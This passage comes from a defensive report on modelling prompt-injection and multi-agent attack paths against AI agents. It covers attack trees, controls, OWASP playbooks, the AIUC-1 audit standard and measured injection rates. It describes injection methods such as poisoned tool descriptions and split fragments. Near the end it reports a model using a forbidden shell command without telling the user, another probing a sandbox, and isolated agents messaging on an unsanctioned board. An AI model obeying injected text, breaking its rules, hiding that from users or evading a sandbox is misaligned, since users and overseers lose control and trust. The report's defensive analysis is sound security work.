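One of the cascades makes the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, such as by giving a task with legal requirements to a coding agent that has no safeguards for them. In another attack, an agent writes answers so long that they push the recipient's own instructions out of its context. According to the study, the cascades do the most harm per successful attack, because compromising one agent makes the whole system fail.

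An outsider might need more than one of these attacks, for example to hijack a task and then get an instruction past another agent. If the 31% covers only the second step, the combined chance would be 0.16 × 0.31, or about 5%.

As with a disease, an infection among agents grows only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. At 31% per recipient, each agent would have to write to at least four others. But a customer-service cascade needs only two or three successful hops along a fixed route, so it can empty an account even at a rate too low for an epidemic.

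Repeating a prompt that rarely works can considerably raise an attack's chance of success. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* also tested a root agent that coordinated sub-agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. One prompt failed in all five trials when sent once per trial. When the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial, it succeeded in three of five. They conclude that repetition can overcome the agents' instructions, but a small, unchanging chance of success on each attempt would explain the result just as well. A prompt that works 6% of the time has a 73% chance of failing five times in a row and a 60% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. Limiting repeated attempts would help under either explanation.

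Five trials are very few, since an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five about 5% of the time. The robot study also ran each multi-agent condition five times, and in those runs the agents completed one task only 40% of the time with no attack. A drop to one success in five under attack could easily be chance.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* also found that a prompt which worked on one agent was likely to work on others. This matters more for an attack tree than any single success rate. Suppose a cascade has to get past three agents, and 30% of hostile messages succeed against each one. If the agents' failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.3³, or under 3%. If all three run on the same model and fail on the same messages, it is close to 30%. The team can find out which figure is closer by sending the same test messages through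 the whole chain instead of testing each agent separately and multiplying the rates.

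## Choosing controls from the tree: playbooks, design limits and audit requirements

An attack tree lets defenders rank controls by the attacks each one stops. A single control stops the attacker from reaching the goal if it removes a leaf that belongs to every minimal attack set; otherwise, the attacker can still use a set that doesn't contain that leaf. Several controls can stop the attacker together if they remove at least one leaf from every set.

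In the credential tree, the team can block every path to the root by removing any one of the four shared leaves, or by removing both the poisoned description and the later change to the tool. Few real controls remove a leaf completely, though, so the team also needs to know how far each one lowers the value at the root. The table starts from the invented figures used earlier, and the reductions are also invented.

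| Control | Leaf it lowers | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.33% |
| Hash check on the tool's definition | Later change, from 0.1 to 0.05 | 1.21% |
| Review of the description before approval | Poisoned description, from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.68% |
| Limit on credentials | Credentials within reach, from 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.17% |
| Limit on outbound traffic | Outbound call, from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.15% |
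| Both limits | Both of the last two leaves | 0.02% |

Different reductions might change the order of the last few rows, but the hash check would stay near the bottom. Even a perfect hash check would leave a 1.08% chance of theft, because the poisoned description would still work.

Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority node. Requiring two for every attack set makes more sense for this tree, and the limits on credentials and outbound traffic already meet that requirement. These limits are independent only if one can fail without the other. If both depend on the same sandbox setting, a mistake in that setting disables both.

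### What a hash check misses

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes whenever the text does. Schneider recommends hashing a tool's description and schema (the format of its inputs) when the developer approves the tool, then comparing the hash on every call. If the attacker later rewrites the description, the hashes no longer match and the developer has to approve the tool again.

The check doesn't help if the description was already malicious when it was approved, because it only detects later changes. It also misses cases where a server's owner changes the code but not the description, after which the tool might start returning hostile instructions in its results. Schneider acknowledges this second case and says that the sandbox, the limits on credentials and outbound traffic, and monitoring must then protect the system without the check.

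Limiting outbound calls to a list of allowed destinations won't stop an attacker who runs the tool's server on his own machine. The developer approved that server, so the agent presumably has permission to contact it. Every call to the tool then goes to the attacker, and the hidden instruction can tell the agent to include the keys in the arguments. Ordinary code could check the arguments and accept only a package name and a version number, although a patient attacker might still encode a key in a series of invented package names.

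So the credential limit is the better control to rely on, even though it ranks slightly lower in the table. The safest version keeps the keys out of the model's context. The model chooses a request, and separate software checks the request's destination before attaching the key.

To stop two malicious tools from working together, one reading credentials and the other sending them out, Schneider would also run each tool in its own sandbox with no shared memory, credential store or communication between processes. That stops the tools from communicating directly, but the agent can still copy a key from the first tool's result into the second tool's arguments. His advice to let the sandbox resolve only the domains the tool needs is easier to apply, and it matters because an attacker can hide data in the domain name being looked up.

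### OWASP's six playbooks

OWASP groups its recommended controls into six playbooks, although its introduction to them mentions five. Each contains preventive, reactive and detective measures. Together they cover all seventeen threats, with T3 and T16 appearing twice. OWASP doesn't rank the measures or report how well they work, so the strongest and weakest measures named below are judgements based on the attack paths traced so far.

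| Playbook | Threats | Strongest measure | Weakest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning manipulation | T6, T7, T8 | Give the agent fewer tools | Count how often the agent tries to change its goals |
| 2. Memory poisoning | T1, T5 | Save only material from trusted sources | Estimate whether a new memory is true |
| 3. Tools and supply chains | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Run tools in containers without access to the wider network, and reset them after each use | Block tools when a live risk score is too high |
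| 4. Identity and privileges | T3, T9, T16 | Let credentials expire quickly and forbid delegation outside predefined workflows | Look for behaviour that doesn't match the agent's history |
| 5. Human reviewers | T10, T15 | Send people fewer requests and keep them for high-impact actions | Have an AI explain the request to the reviewer |
| 6. Communication between agents | T12, T13, T14 | Let each agent contact only the agents its role requires | Score how far each agent deserves trust |

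Several of the weak measures look for repeated or unusual activity. An injection that works the first time changes the agent's goal only once, and a single tool call can export a whole customer table, so a count may never reach its threshold. These measures are more useful against attacks that need repetition, such as resource overload or requests that loop between agents.

OWASP's labels "preventive", "reactive" and "detective" are unreliable. OWASP lists user approval for financial tool calls as reactive, but approval is useful only before the call. It also lists automatic suspension of runaway processes as detective, although suspension is a response.

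Playbook 5 is the least substantial. Its reactive step is meant to identify AI-induced manipulation of people, but both measures it lists concern changes to the agent's goals and also appear in Playbook 1. Neither would help the employee whose copilot has given her the attacker's bank details. She needs a rule outside the agent, such as calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records before paying into a new account.

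### Limits that code can enforce

Most of the stronger measures are limits that ordinary code enforces even when the model is working from false information. The weaker ones mostly depend on a model or a statistical score correctly identifying what is true, safe or normal.

OWASP's "probabilistic truth-checking", for example, compares a new memory with trusted sources. That may work for a published price, but there may be no trusted source for a colleague's new email address, and the memory experiments showed how easily a detector misses a politely stated false fact. Trust scores reflect past behaviour, so a triage agent that has behaved well for a year still has an excellent score when a hostile ticket arrives. OWASP also recommends that several agents agree before a risky action, but agents built on the same model may all accept the same hostile message.

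Enforcing a rule doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing. Under Playbook 6, agents authenticate and encrypt their messages, which prevents forgery, but a hijacked triage agent would still sign its poisoned message correctly.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that logs record a tool call but can't stop it, and that most agent software executes the model's calls without passing them through a common checkpoint. They propose a firewall that examines each call before it runs. AWS's guidance, *Secure agent tool usage*, likewise recommends authorising every call against a written policy, using the identities of both the agent and the user who started the request. In the customer-service cascade, the policy could allow new payout details only on the account of the customer who opened the ticket. The software should take that customer's identity from the login, since the attacker can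 write any name in the ticket.

The software has to repeat the permission check on every call. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a support agent keeps using permissions it received at start-up. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent calls account-management functions without a new check. Permissions should also be limited to what the task requires. In another example from the same source, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it can write anywhere in the file system.

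Detectors are still worth having. If one blocked 80% of the instructions that the agent would otherwise follow, the chance of theft in the credential tree would fall from 1.33% to 0.27%. But an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it passes, so a rate measured on past attacks may not hold for new ones. A cautious team would first calculate the root probability without the detector and make sure the risk is acceptable.

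### Approval by tired people

Human approval is partly an enforceable limit, because software can refuse to act until someone approves, but its value depends on how well that person reviews the request. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an injection escalates thousands of low-priority requests, and the reviewers rubber-stamp large fraudulent payments among them. If five reviewers split 3,000 requests over an eight-hour day without breaks, they have 48 seconds for each request.

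OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, capping the number of requests and spreading the work among reviewers. A fixed rule, such as automatically paying claims under €50, is easy to enforce. But an attacker can split a large fraud into €49 claims, so the company also needs a limit on each person's total.

Two of OWASP's other suggestions, ordering the queue by AI trust scores and giving reviewers AI-written explanations, could make things worse. If the hostile text can influence the scores or explanations, the fraudulent payment may sink to the bottom of the queue or arrive with a reassuring summary. It would be safer for ordinary code to show the payee, the amount and whether the bank details have changed recently.

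Schneider proposes increasing scrutiny when reviewers approve more than 95% of requests, and requiring a second approval for large transactions. The approval rate is ambiguous, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were legitimate. Mixing in a few fake requests that should be rejected, and counting how many the reviewers catch, would measure their attention more directly. The share they miss can then be used in the tree as the attacker's chance of success at that step. If reviewers catch 90% of bad requests, the attacker's chance is 10%. If fatigue reduces the catch rate to 30%, it rises to 70%.

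### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other controls remove whole families of paths, so the team can skip much of this estimation. An agent has what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can read private data, takes in text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. Schneider checks every type of session for these three properties. If a session has all of them, he would remove one, even if the individual leaves have low scores.

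This works because nearly every tree for an attack that leaks data through injected text has the same three leaves under an AND node: private data, untrusted content and external communication. The inbox assistant has the first two as soon as it opens the mailbox, because the mail is private and strangers wrote some of it. The team can either remove every form of external communication, including calendar invitations and images in the displayed answer, or split the work so that the session reading outside mail has no access to the tax documents.

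The trifecta is a test for leaks, so it is little help with an agent that deletes bookings or gives away charter flights. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval.

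An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, a stranger could use an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website to deface the site, even if the agent holds no private data. The rule works best for finding designs that need more protection.

The rule also depends on where one session ends. Suppose the inbox assistant reads outside mail in a session where it can't send anything, and saves a note. In the next session it reads no mail, but it has private data, a sending function and the note. Unless the team counts the note as untrusted, each session satisfies the rule and the attack still works. Groups of agents have the same problem. The triage agent reads strangers' text but can't access accounts, while the transaction agent can change accounts but doesn't receive customers' tickets directly. The team should apply the rule to everything the hostile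 text can reach, which here means all the agents together.

### Keeping hostile text out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that lets an agent read untrusted text without letting that text determine its actions. For example, if a user asks the assistant to send Bob the agenda from Anna's latest email, the assistant can read the email without the email's text determining what it does.

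1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Anna's latest email, extract the agenda, send it to Bob.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the agenda.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks a policy on whether Bob may receive this data.

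An instruction hidden in Anna's email can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email. This removes the attack tree's path from the email text to the planner, so the team no longer has to estimate how often a model will resist such instructions.

The email can still corrupt the agenda itself. If the user asks for a supplier's bank details and the only source is a forged invoice, the program will run correctly and return the attacker's account number.

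Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, reaches a similar result by labelling data. Costa and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of data has one label for how trustworthy it is and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the lower level of trust and keeps only the readers allowed to see both. If Anna and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may receive a summary of the two. A policy can then block untrusted data from influencing a payment, or block the agent from sending data to anyone not on that data's list of readers.

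Labels tend to spread. Once the planner reads one email from a stranger, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from sending anything for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by storing the email in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

Both designs prevent the agent from doing some tasks. It can't plan a request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks" until something reads the email. A reply to an address that appears only in a message's text may need the user's approval, and frequent approval requests bring back the problem of reviewer fatigue. The designs suit jobs whose steps are clear from the request, such as filing invoices or forwarding agendas, much better than open-ended research.

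Some organisations will find it cheaper to stop using an agent for a particular job. The Australian centre and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs to exist. Many companies would find that advice too strict for the agents they already run, but under it, anyone who wants to connect an agent to the payment system has to justify doing so.

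### Matching controls to AIUC-1

A team may also have to prove to customers that its controls exist. AIUC-1 is a standard for that purpose, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has about fifty requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to Schneider, a certificate lasts one year, with technical retests every quarter. Each requirement lists the evidence a team must provide. For example, requirement B006 covers preventing unauthorised actions by agents, and its evidence includes the configuration that shows which services and MCP servers the agent can reach.

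OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), the crosswalk published on 25 May, maps this standard and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications to each other, so a reader can start from a risk or a requirement. A mapping is "primary" if the requirement addresses the core of the risk, and "secondary" if it gives support or addresses a related consequence. Logging is primary for memory poisoning (ASI06), which is very hard to detect without records, but secondary for goal hijacking (ASI01), where prevention comes first.

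Schneider stresses that the crosswalk is meant to show "relevance, not sufficiency", and his own mapping of the credential tree illustrates why. The table adds notes on the fit and an unofficial row for the agent's compliance, which is not a leaf in his tree.

| Leaf | Risk | Requirements | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server installed | ASI04 | E006, E009, B008 | E006 concerns checks on model providers, not on the authors of tools |
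| Poisoned description | ASI01 | B002, B005, B006 | Input filters may miss the instruction |
| Later change to the tool | ASI04 | E009, B008, optional item B006.3 | The optional item covers changed definitions, not changed behaviour |
| Agent acts on the instructions | ASI01 | B001 | Adversarial tests measure compliance without preventing it |
| Credentials within reach | ASI03 | B006, B007, D003 | Good, if the configuration covers this agent |
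| Outbound call | ASI02 | B006, D003, B008 | Good, except for calls to the attacker's own approved server |

Schneider notes that four requirements recur in the primary mappings. B006 and D003 (restricting unsafe tool calls) each apply to six of the ten risks. B008 applies to five and E015 (logging) to four. E009 (monitoring third parties' access) also applies to four, although he leaves it off his list. A weak version of any of these would undermine many mappings, but the count doesn't show which requirement blocks a given attack path.

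His order of work is sensible. The team builds the tree, chooses the control that blocks each leaf, and only then looks for a matching requirement in the standard. If there is none, the team records the leaf as the reason for the control, because someone trimming the company's controls to match the standard might otherwise delete it.

### The eight gaps after the July 2026 release

The crosswalk also lists eight areas where OWASP's guidance calls for controls that AIUC-1 lacked or covered only partly. In May, AIUC-1 had no dedicated requirement for gaps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and its existing requirements needed additions to cover the other four. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and Schneider compared the list with the July 2026 release. In the table, "core" controls apply by default, while "supplemental" ones apply only if the company includes them in the audit's scope.

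| Gap | Core | Supplemental | Still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication between agents | Mutual authentication | Signed messages | Protection against replayed messages |
| 2. Agent identity and containment | None listed | Verifiable identity for each agent, no silent inheritance of permissions | Kill switches, containment of running agents |
| 3. Supply-chain attestation | None listed | Code signing, integrity of tool definitions | Signed tool manifests, version control for prompts |
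| 4. Cascading failures | Rate limits, transaction caps, circuit breakers on tool calls | None listed | Separation of planner and executor, caps on total damage |
| 5. Tool infrastructure | Registration of MCP servers, a log of every tool call | Records of delegation between agents | Checks that tools do only what they advertise |
| 6. Monitoring of running agents | Monitoring of actions | Sandboxing, policy checks before execution, scans of configuration files | None listed |
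| 7. Resource and cost abuse | Quotas for each tool, limits over time | None listed | Budget controls, alerts for abnormal spending |
| 8. Input and output formats | Validation of outputs | Validation of data to and from MCP tools | Fixed formats between the agent and its model |

Gap 5 has closed the most. Core controls don't fully cover any of the eight gaps, and the supplemental column includes sandboxing and policy checks before execution, two of the strongest measures in this section. A company could therefore hold a certificate even if no auditor had examined either measure. The customer-service cascade falls mainly under gaps 1, 2 and 4, where a buyer would have to ask separately about a kill switch or the separation of planning from execution.

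Requirement numbers change too. The crosswalk still refers to E007, the requirement on approving system changes, but AIUC has since retired it. A team should check every number against the current release before putting it in a report.

### Who earns money from the audit

The commercial interests behind *AIUC-1* and its certificate are unusually concentrated. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. The article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

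AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost them money. That argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. AIUC says in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) that "leading insurers" offer the cover. If those insurers also pay most of the claims, AIUC has less to lose from an easy test, although insurers with heavy losses would presumably stop relying on the test.

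The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor. It also decides which agent the audit covers, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". A buyer should therefore check that the certified version has the same tools, model and data flows as the version being sold. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, describes its evidence collection as independent, but it competes for repeat business from the companies it audits.

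Others also have a financial interest. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AIUC has raised about €47 million from investors, who will want it to issue many certificates. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) promotes software for managing compliance with the standard. Schneider, who recommends the crosswalk, sells assessments that use the same method.

The AICPA is the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of service providers' controls. In October 2026 it joined AIUC in offering a certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the two organisations' claim that the certification is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership brings in an established professional body, which AIUC-1 had lacked, and gives accountants a new service to sell.

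## What the methods miss in multi-step injection chains

A team can build an attack tree, block every path in it and pass an audit, but an attack that the tree underrated or left out may still succeed. This is partly because the usual arithmetic treats an attack's steps as independent, while injected text links them. Analysts also lack some information when they draw the tree, including what the agent and its attackers will do later.

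### One text behind several steps

An attack that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if they all succeed or fail together. Injection attacks can come close to the latter, since one email may get the inbox assistant to search the mailbox, pick out the tax documents, call the mail tool, save a note for next time and leave all of this out of its summary.

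Even partial dependence spoils the estimate. Say that half of all hostile emails suit the model and get through each step 90% of the time, while the other half get through each step 10% of the time. The average is still 50% per step, but the chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

nearly ten times the figure for independent steps. Someone who measured each step separately would see only the 50%.

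If a team doesn't know how the steps depend on one another, it can calculate only a range. For an AND node whose *n* children have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

If five steps each have a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the steps are related. In the credential tree, multiplication gives a 1.33% chance of theft, but the ceiling is 10%, the chance that the developer installs the server. Restricting outbound calls cuts the product to 0.15% but leaves the ceiling at 10%. That ceiling is much too high for this tree, because a developer's choice of server has little to do with whether the agent can reach her keys. It is more realistic for steps that all depend on how the model reacts to the same text. MATRA's rule gives a scenario the grade of its lowest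 objective, which corresponds to the ceiling, so it suits such steps better than multiplication does.

The best remedy is to separate the leaves that depend on the hostile text from those that depend on the configuration, and test the first group as a unit. If the team runs the email attack 100 times on a copy of the assistant and all five steps succeed in 40 of those runs, it can replace the five leaves with one leaf with a probability of 0.4. This takes more work than testing the steps one by one, since the copy needs working tools and realistic data. The estimate also applies only to the wordings the team tried.

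### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most leaf values are guesses, and a measured value can mislead just as badly if the attacker in the test never changed tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

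Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, scored the system's response, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. Nasr and colleagues automated this with gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output; with reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its scores; and with an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the better attempts. They also ran a competition in which over 500 people attacked the systems by hand for $20,000 in prizes.

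The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks passages with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat them | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text with a separate model | Above 90% |
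| PIGuard | Does the same | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two defences as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks either. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious order to disobey the user. One looked like a company rule about record-keeping, and a detector that blocked every such message would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

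These figures apply to a very well-equipped attacker. The search program had access to each detector's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues ignored the cost of an attack to test whether a defence could be broken at all. A stranger who sends one email to an assistant he has never used has no such feedback. The team can therefore score the tree twice, using results from fixed attacks for the stranger and results from adaptive attacks for someone who can practise on a copy. In the credential tree, a detector that blocks 80% of injected instructions lowers the chance of theft to 0.27%, but the chance rises to 1.26% if an attacker can get past the detector 95% of the time.

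The study gives reason to distrust low values on attack-tree leaves where the defence is a filter or model training. None of the twelve defences it tested was a hard limit on the agent's permissions or a design such as CaMeL, which stops untrusted text from changing the plan, so the study doesn't show that a restriction on outbound traffic would fail in the same way.

### Injection rates in 2026

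Newer models resist injection much better than earlier ones, at least in their developers' tests. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 5 model on a benchmark of indirect injections drawn from a red-teaming competition. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate as if repeated attempts were independent.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
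|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Rounding may explain part of the gap for the two Claude models, but not for Sol. Some test cases are presumably easy and others nearly impossible, so retrying helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. The choice of model within a family matters too. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, over twice as often as attacks on Sol.

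Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that testing with a fixed set of attacks can give false confidence. It therefore also used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts (about 15 of 2,800) against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

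All of those successes came in one scenario. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.54% chance, Shade would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that one scenario and none did in the others. A team that enters 0.54% in its attack tree may therefore be wrong whichever kind of scenario its agent resembles. Finding out what was different about that one scenario is more useful.

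The attack success rate for one type of work is also a poor guide to the rate for another. The next table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
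| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The three tests used different attacks, so the columns are best read separately. Mythos 5 is the second most robust of these models at coding but almost the least robust at browsing. Using its coding rate as the compliance leaf for a browsing agent would badly underestimate the risk. The coding figures may also overstate the newest models' robustness, because Anthropic optimised the coding attacker against an earlier set of models.

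The same safeguard can reduce risk by different amounts for different models. In the coding test, probes that inspect tool results cut the attack success rate by about 70% for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. Perhaps the attacks that fooled Mythos 5 were also the ones the probes missed. Only about 35 of 8,000 attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, which is too few to be sure, but the result is a reason to test the model and the detector together.

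For browsing, Anthropic adds a classifier that checks the agent's outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that this classifier and the layer that checks incoming text fail independently because they examine different things. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but without any successful attacks, it can't show whether the layers would fail together. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the ones a team cares about, the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval).

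OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. How the attack reaches the model still matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, resisted direct attacks well but did worse when hostile text arrived through tools and outside content, as it does in most attacks on agents.

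OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and then tested it with GPT-Red evaluations. Nasr and colleagues say that in earlier work on image models, training gave real protection only when the attacker kept improving during training, and only against the kinds of attack it used. GPT-Red seems to meet the first condition, but Astra's protection may not extend to other kinds of attack, so it would be wise to treat 0.21% as the rate for attackers who resemble GPT-Red.

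People may no longer be the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with a search program on selected scenarios. The humans together broke all of them, and the program broke 69%. OpenAI later reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The tests had different rules and OpenAI was assessing its own tool, so the results don't prove that machines are now better attackers than people, but they do suggest using both to test the important leaves of an attack tree.

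Any of these numbers can also go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The attacker never succeeded against a coding agent running the same model. By July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 computer-use scenarios. A leaf with a measured value should list the model's name, the type of work, the number of attempts and the date of the test.

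### Paths and combinations nobody listed

An attack tree contains only attacks that someone on the team thought of or found in a catalogue. Schneider tries to extend the tree by choosing controls and then asking what happens if an attacker bypasses each one, if somebody misconfigures it, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts. This is a good way to find another route around a known control, but it is less likely to reveal an attack that never meets any of the controls.

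Injection widens the gap because harmless-looking fragments may combine into an instruction. For example, one document could define a "complete supplier record" as including bank details, and an email from a stranger could ask for the complete record. Neither text tells the assistant to leak anything, so a scanner that checks one document at a time will miss the attack. In the MemPoison experiments, this kind of splitting was effective in an agent's memory, but it doesn't require memory. If the context holds 20 documents, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to draw a branch for each.

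It helps to start from the harm instead. However the fragments combine, the bank details have to leave through some tool, link or displayed image. A team has a much better chance of listing these exits than of listing every combination of texts, and it can restrict the exits without knowing what the attacker will write. The list can still be incomplete. EchoLeak, for example, had a route out through an approved Microsoft service.

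A team can also estimate how many attack paths it has missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two analysts work separately on the same system. Suppose one finds 12 paths, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four are missing. The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that every path is equally easy to find. Two people working from the same OWASP list will tend to miss the same paths, which makes the estimate too low. It is still better than no estimate, and a small overlap between the lists is a clear sign that the tree isn't finished.

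### Flows that appear at run time

An agent can also create data flows outside the design. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A diagram drawn from the design would have had no arrows between those agents. The finding concerns the agents' own behaviour, not an injection, but hostile text could spread over such a board as easily as any other message.

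The undrawn flow is sometimes much more modest. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found at least one case in which a near-final version of Opus 5 could not read a website with its web-fetching tool and used a shell command instead, which its instructions clearly forbade. It didn't tell the user it had broken the rule. A diagram of such an agent might show the web tool's connection to the internet but not the shell's.

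An earlier version of the same model tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions to run web searches. The attempt failed because the sandbox did not have the weakness the model tried to exploit. Such behaviour was rare, occurring in under 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored. In the other case, only a written instruction stood in the way, and the model reasoned its way past it.

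The team's system diagram should include every connection the software permits, even if the agent is not supposed to use it. An arrow can be removed once code blocks the connection and somebody has tested the block. "Isolated" is best treated as a leaf in the attack tree with its own chance of failure. The team can also compare the diagram with network logs from time to time, since an address or shared folder that appears only in the logs indicates a flow that nobody has analysed.

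### When the tree goes out of date

Every new tool enlarges the tree. The inbox assistant has six untrusted sources and four exits, which makes 24 possible paths. If the user connects a chat app that can receive strangers' messages and send replies, there are seven sources and five exits, which makes 35.

A new tool may also look harmless when it is added. Dehghantanha gives the example of a malicious calculator plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. If the agent can install plugins itself, it might add one like this in the middle of a task, when no analyst is watching.

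The model can also change while the tools stay the same. Anthropic's safety classifiers can make a system that normally uses Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, which followed injected instructions about 13 times as often in the coding test. Anthropic describes the fallback as safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. For injection, however, the attack tree should use the higher of the two models' compliance rates unless the team knows that the fallback can't happen in its product.

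A yearly review can't keep up with changes to an agent's setup. It works better to link the attack tree to an inventory of the tools, permissions, models and data sources the tree is based on, and to have ordinary code block any tool that isn't listed. Someone then has to review the tree before approving a new tool. This will irritate users, especially those who chose the agent because it could add tools by itself. A team might allow new tools automatically in sessions that hold no private data and require a review everywhere else.

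### How well the methods themselves have done

Schneider says he keeps finding incomplete threat models when he reviews systems ranging from document assistants to multi-agent customer-service platforms. His experience is useful evidence, but he does not report how many systems he reviewed or how many threats each method found. The other evidence for these methods has similar limits. Van hamme and colleagues worked through one invented deployment, STRIDE-AI was tried on one chatbot, and the scenarios in OWASP's multi-agent guide are plausible but invented. The experiments on attack–defence trees had many more participants, but they tested whether people could read and edit the diagrams.

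These case studies and comprehension tests give good reason to think that the methods are usable. None of them compares attack trees, STRIDE, MAESTRO and model-generated threat models on the same agent by counting the threats each one finds and misses, so they give little reason to prefer one method to another.

A proper comparison would have teams apply different methods to the original design of an agent whose attack path later became public. Researchers would count how many teams found the path and record each team's false alarms and hours spent. Language models would need to be tested on attacks disclosed after their training, since a model trained on reports of EchoLeak can produce a convincing threat model of Copilot from memory.

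Case studies are probably so common because comparing methods experimentally requires many teams. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method that finds the attack path 50% of the time and one that finds it 70% of the time, researchers would need about 93 teams per method. Testing each team on several attack paths would reduce that number somewhat.

### The promptware kill chain

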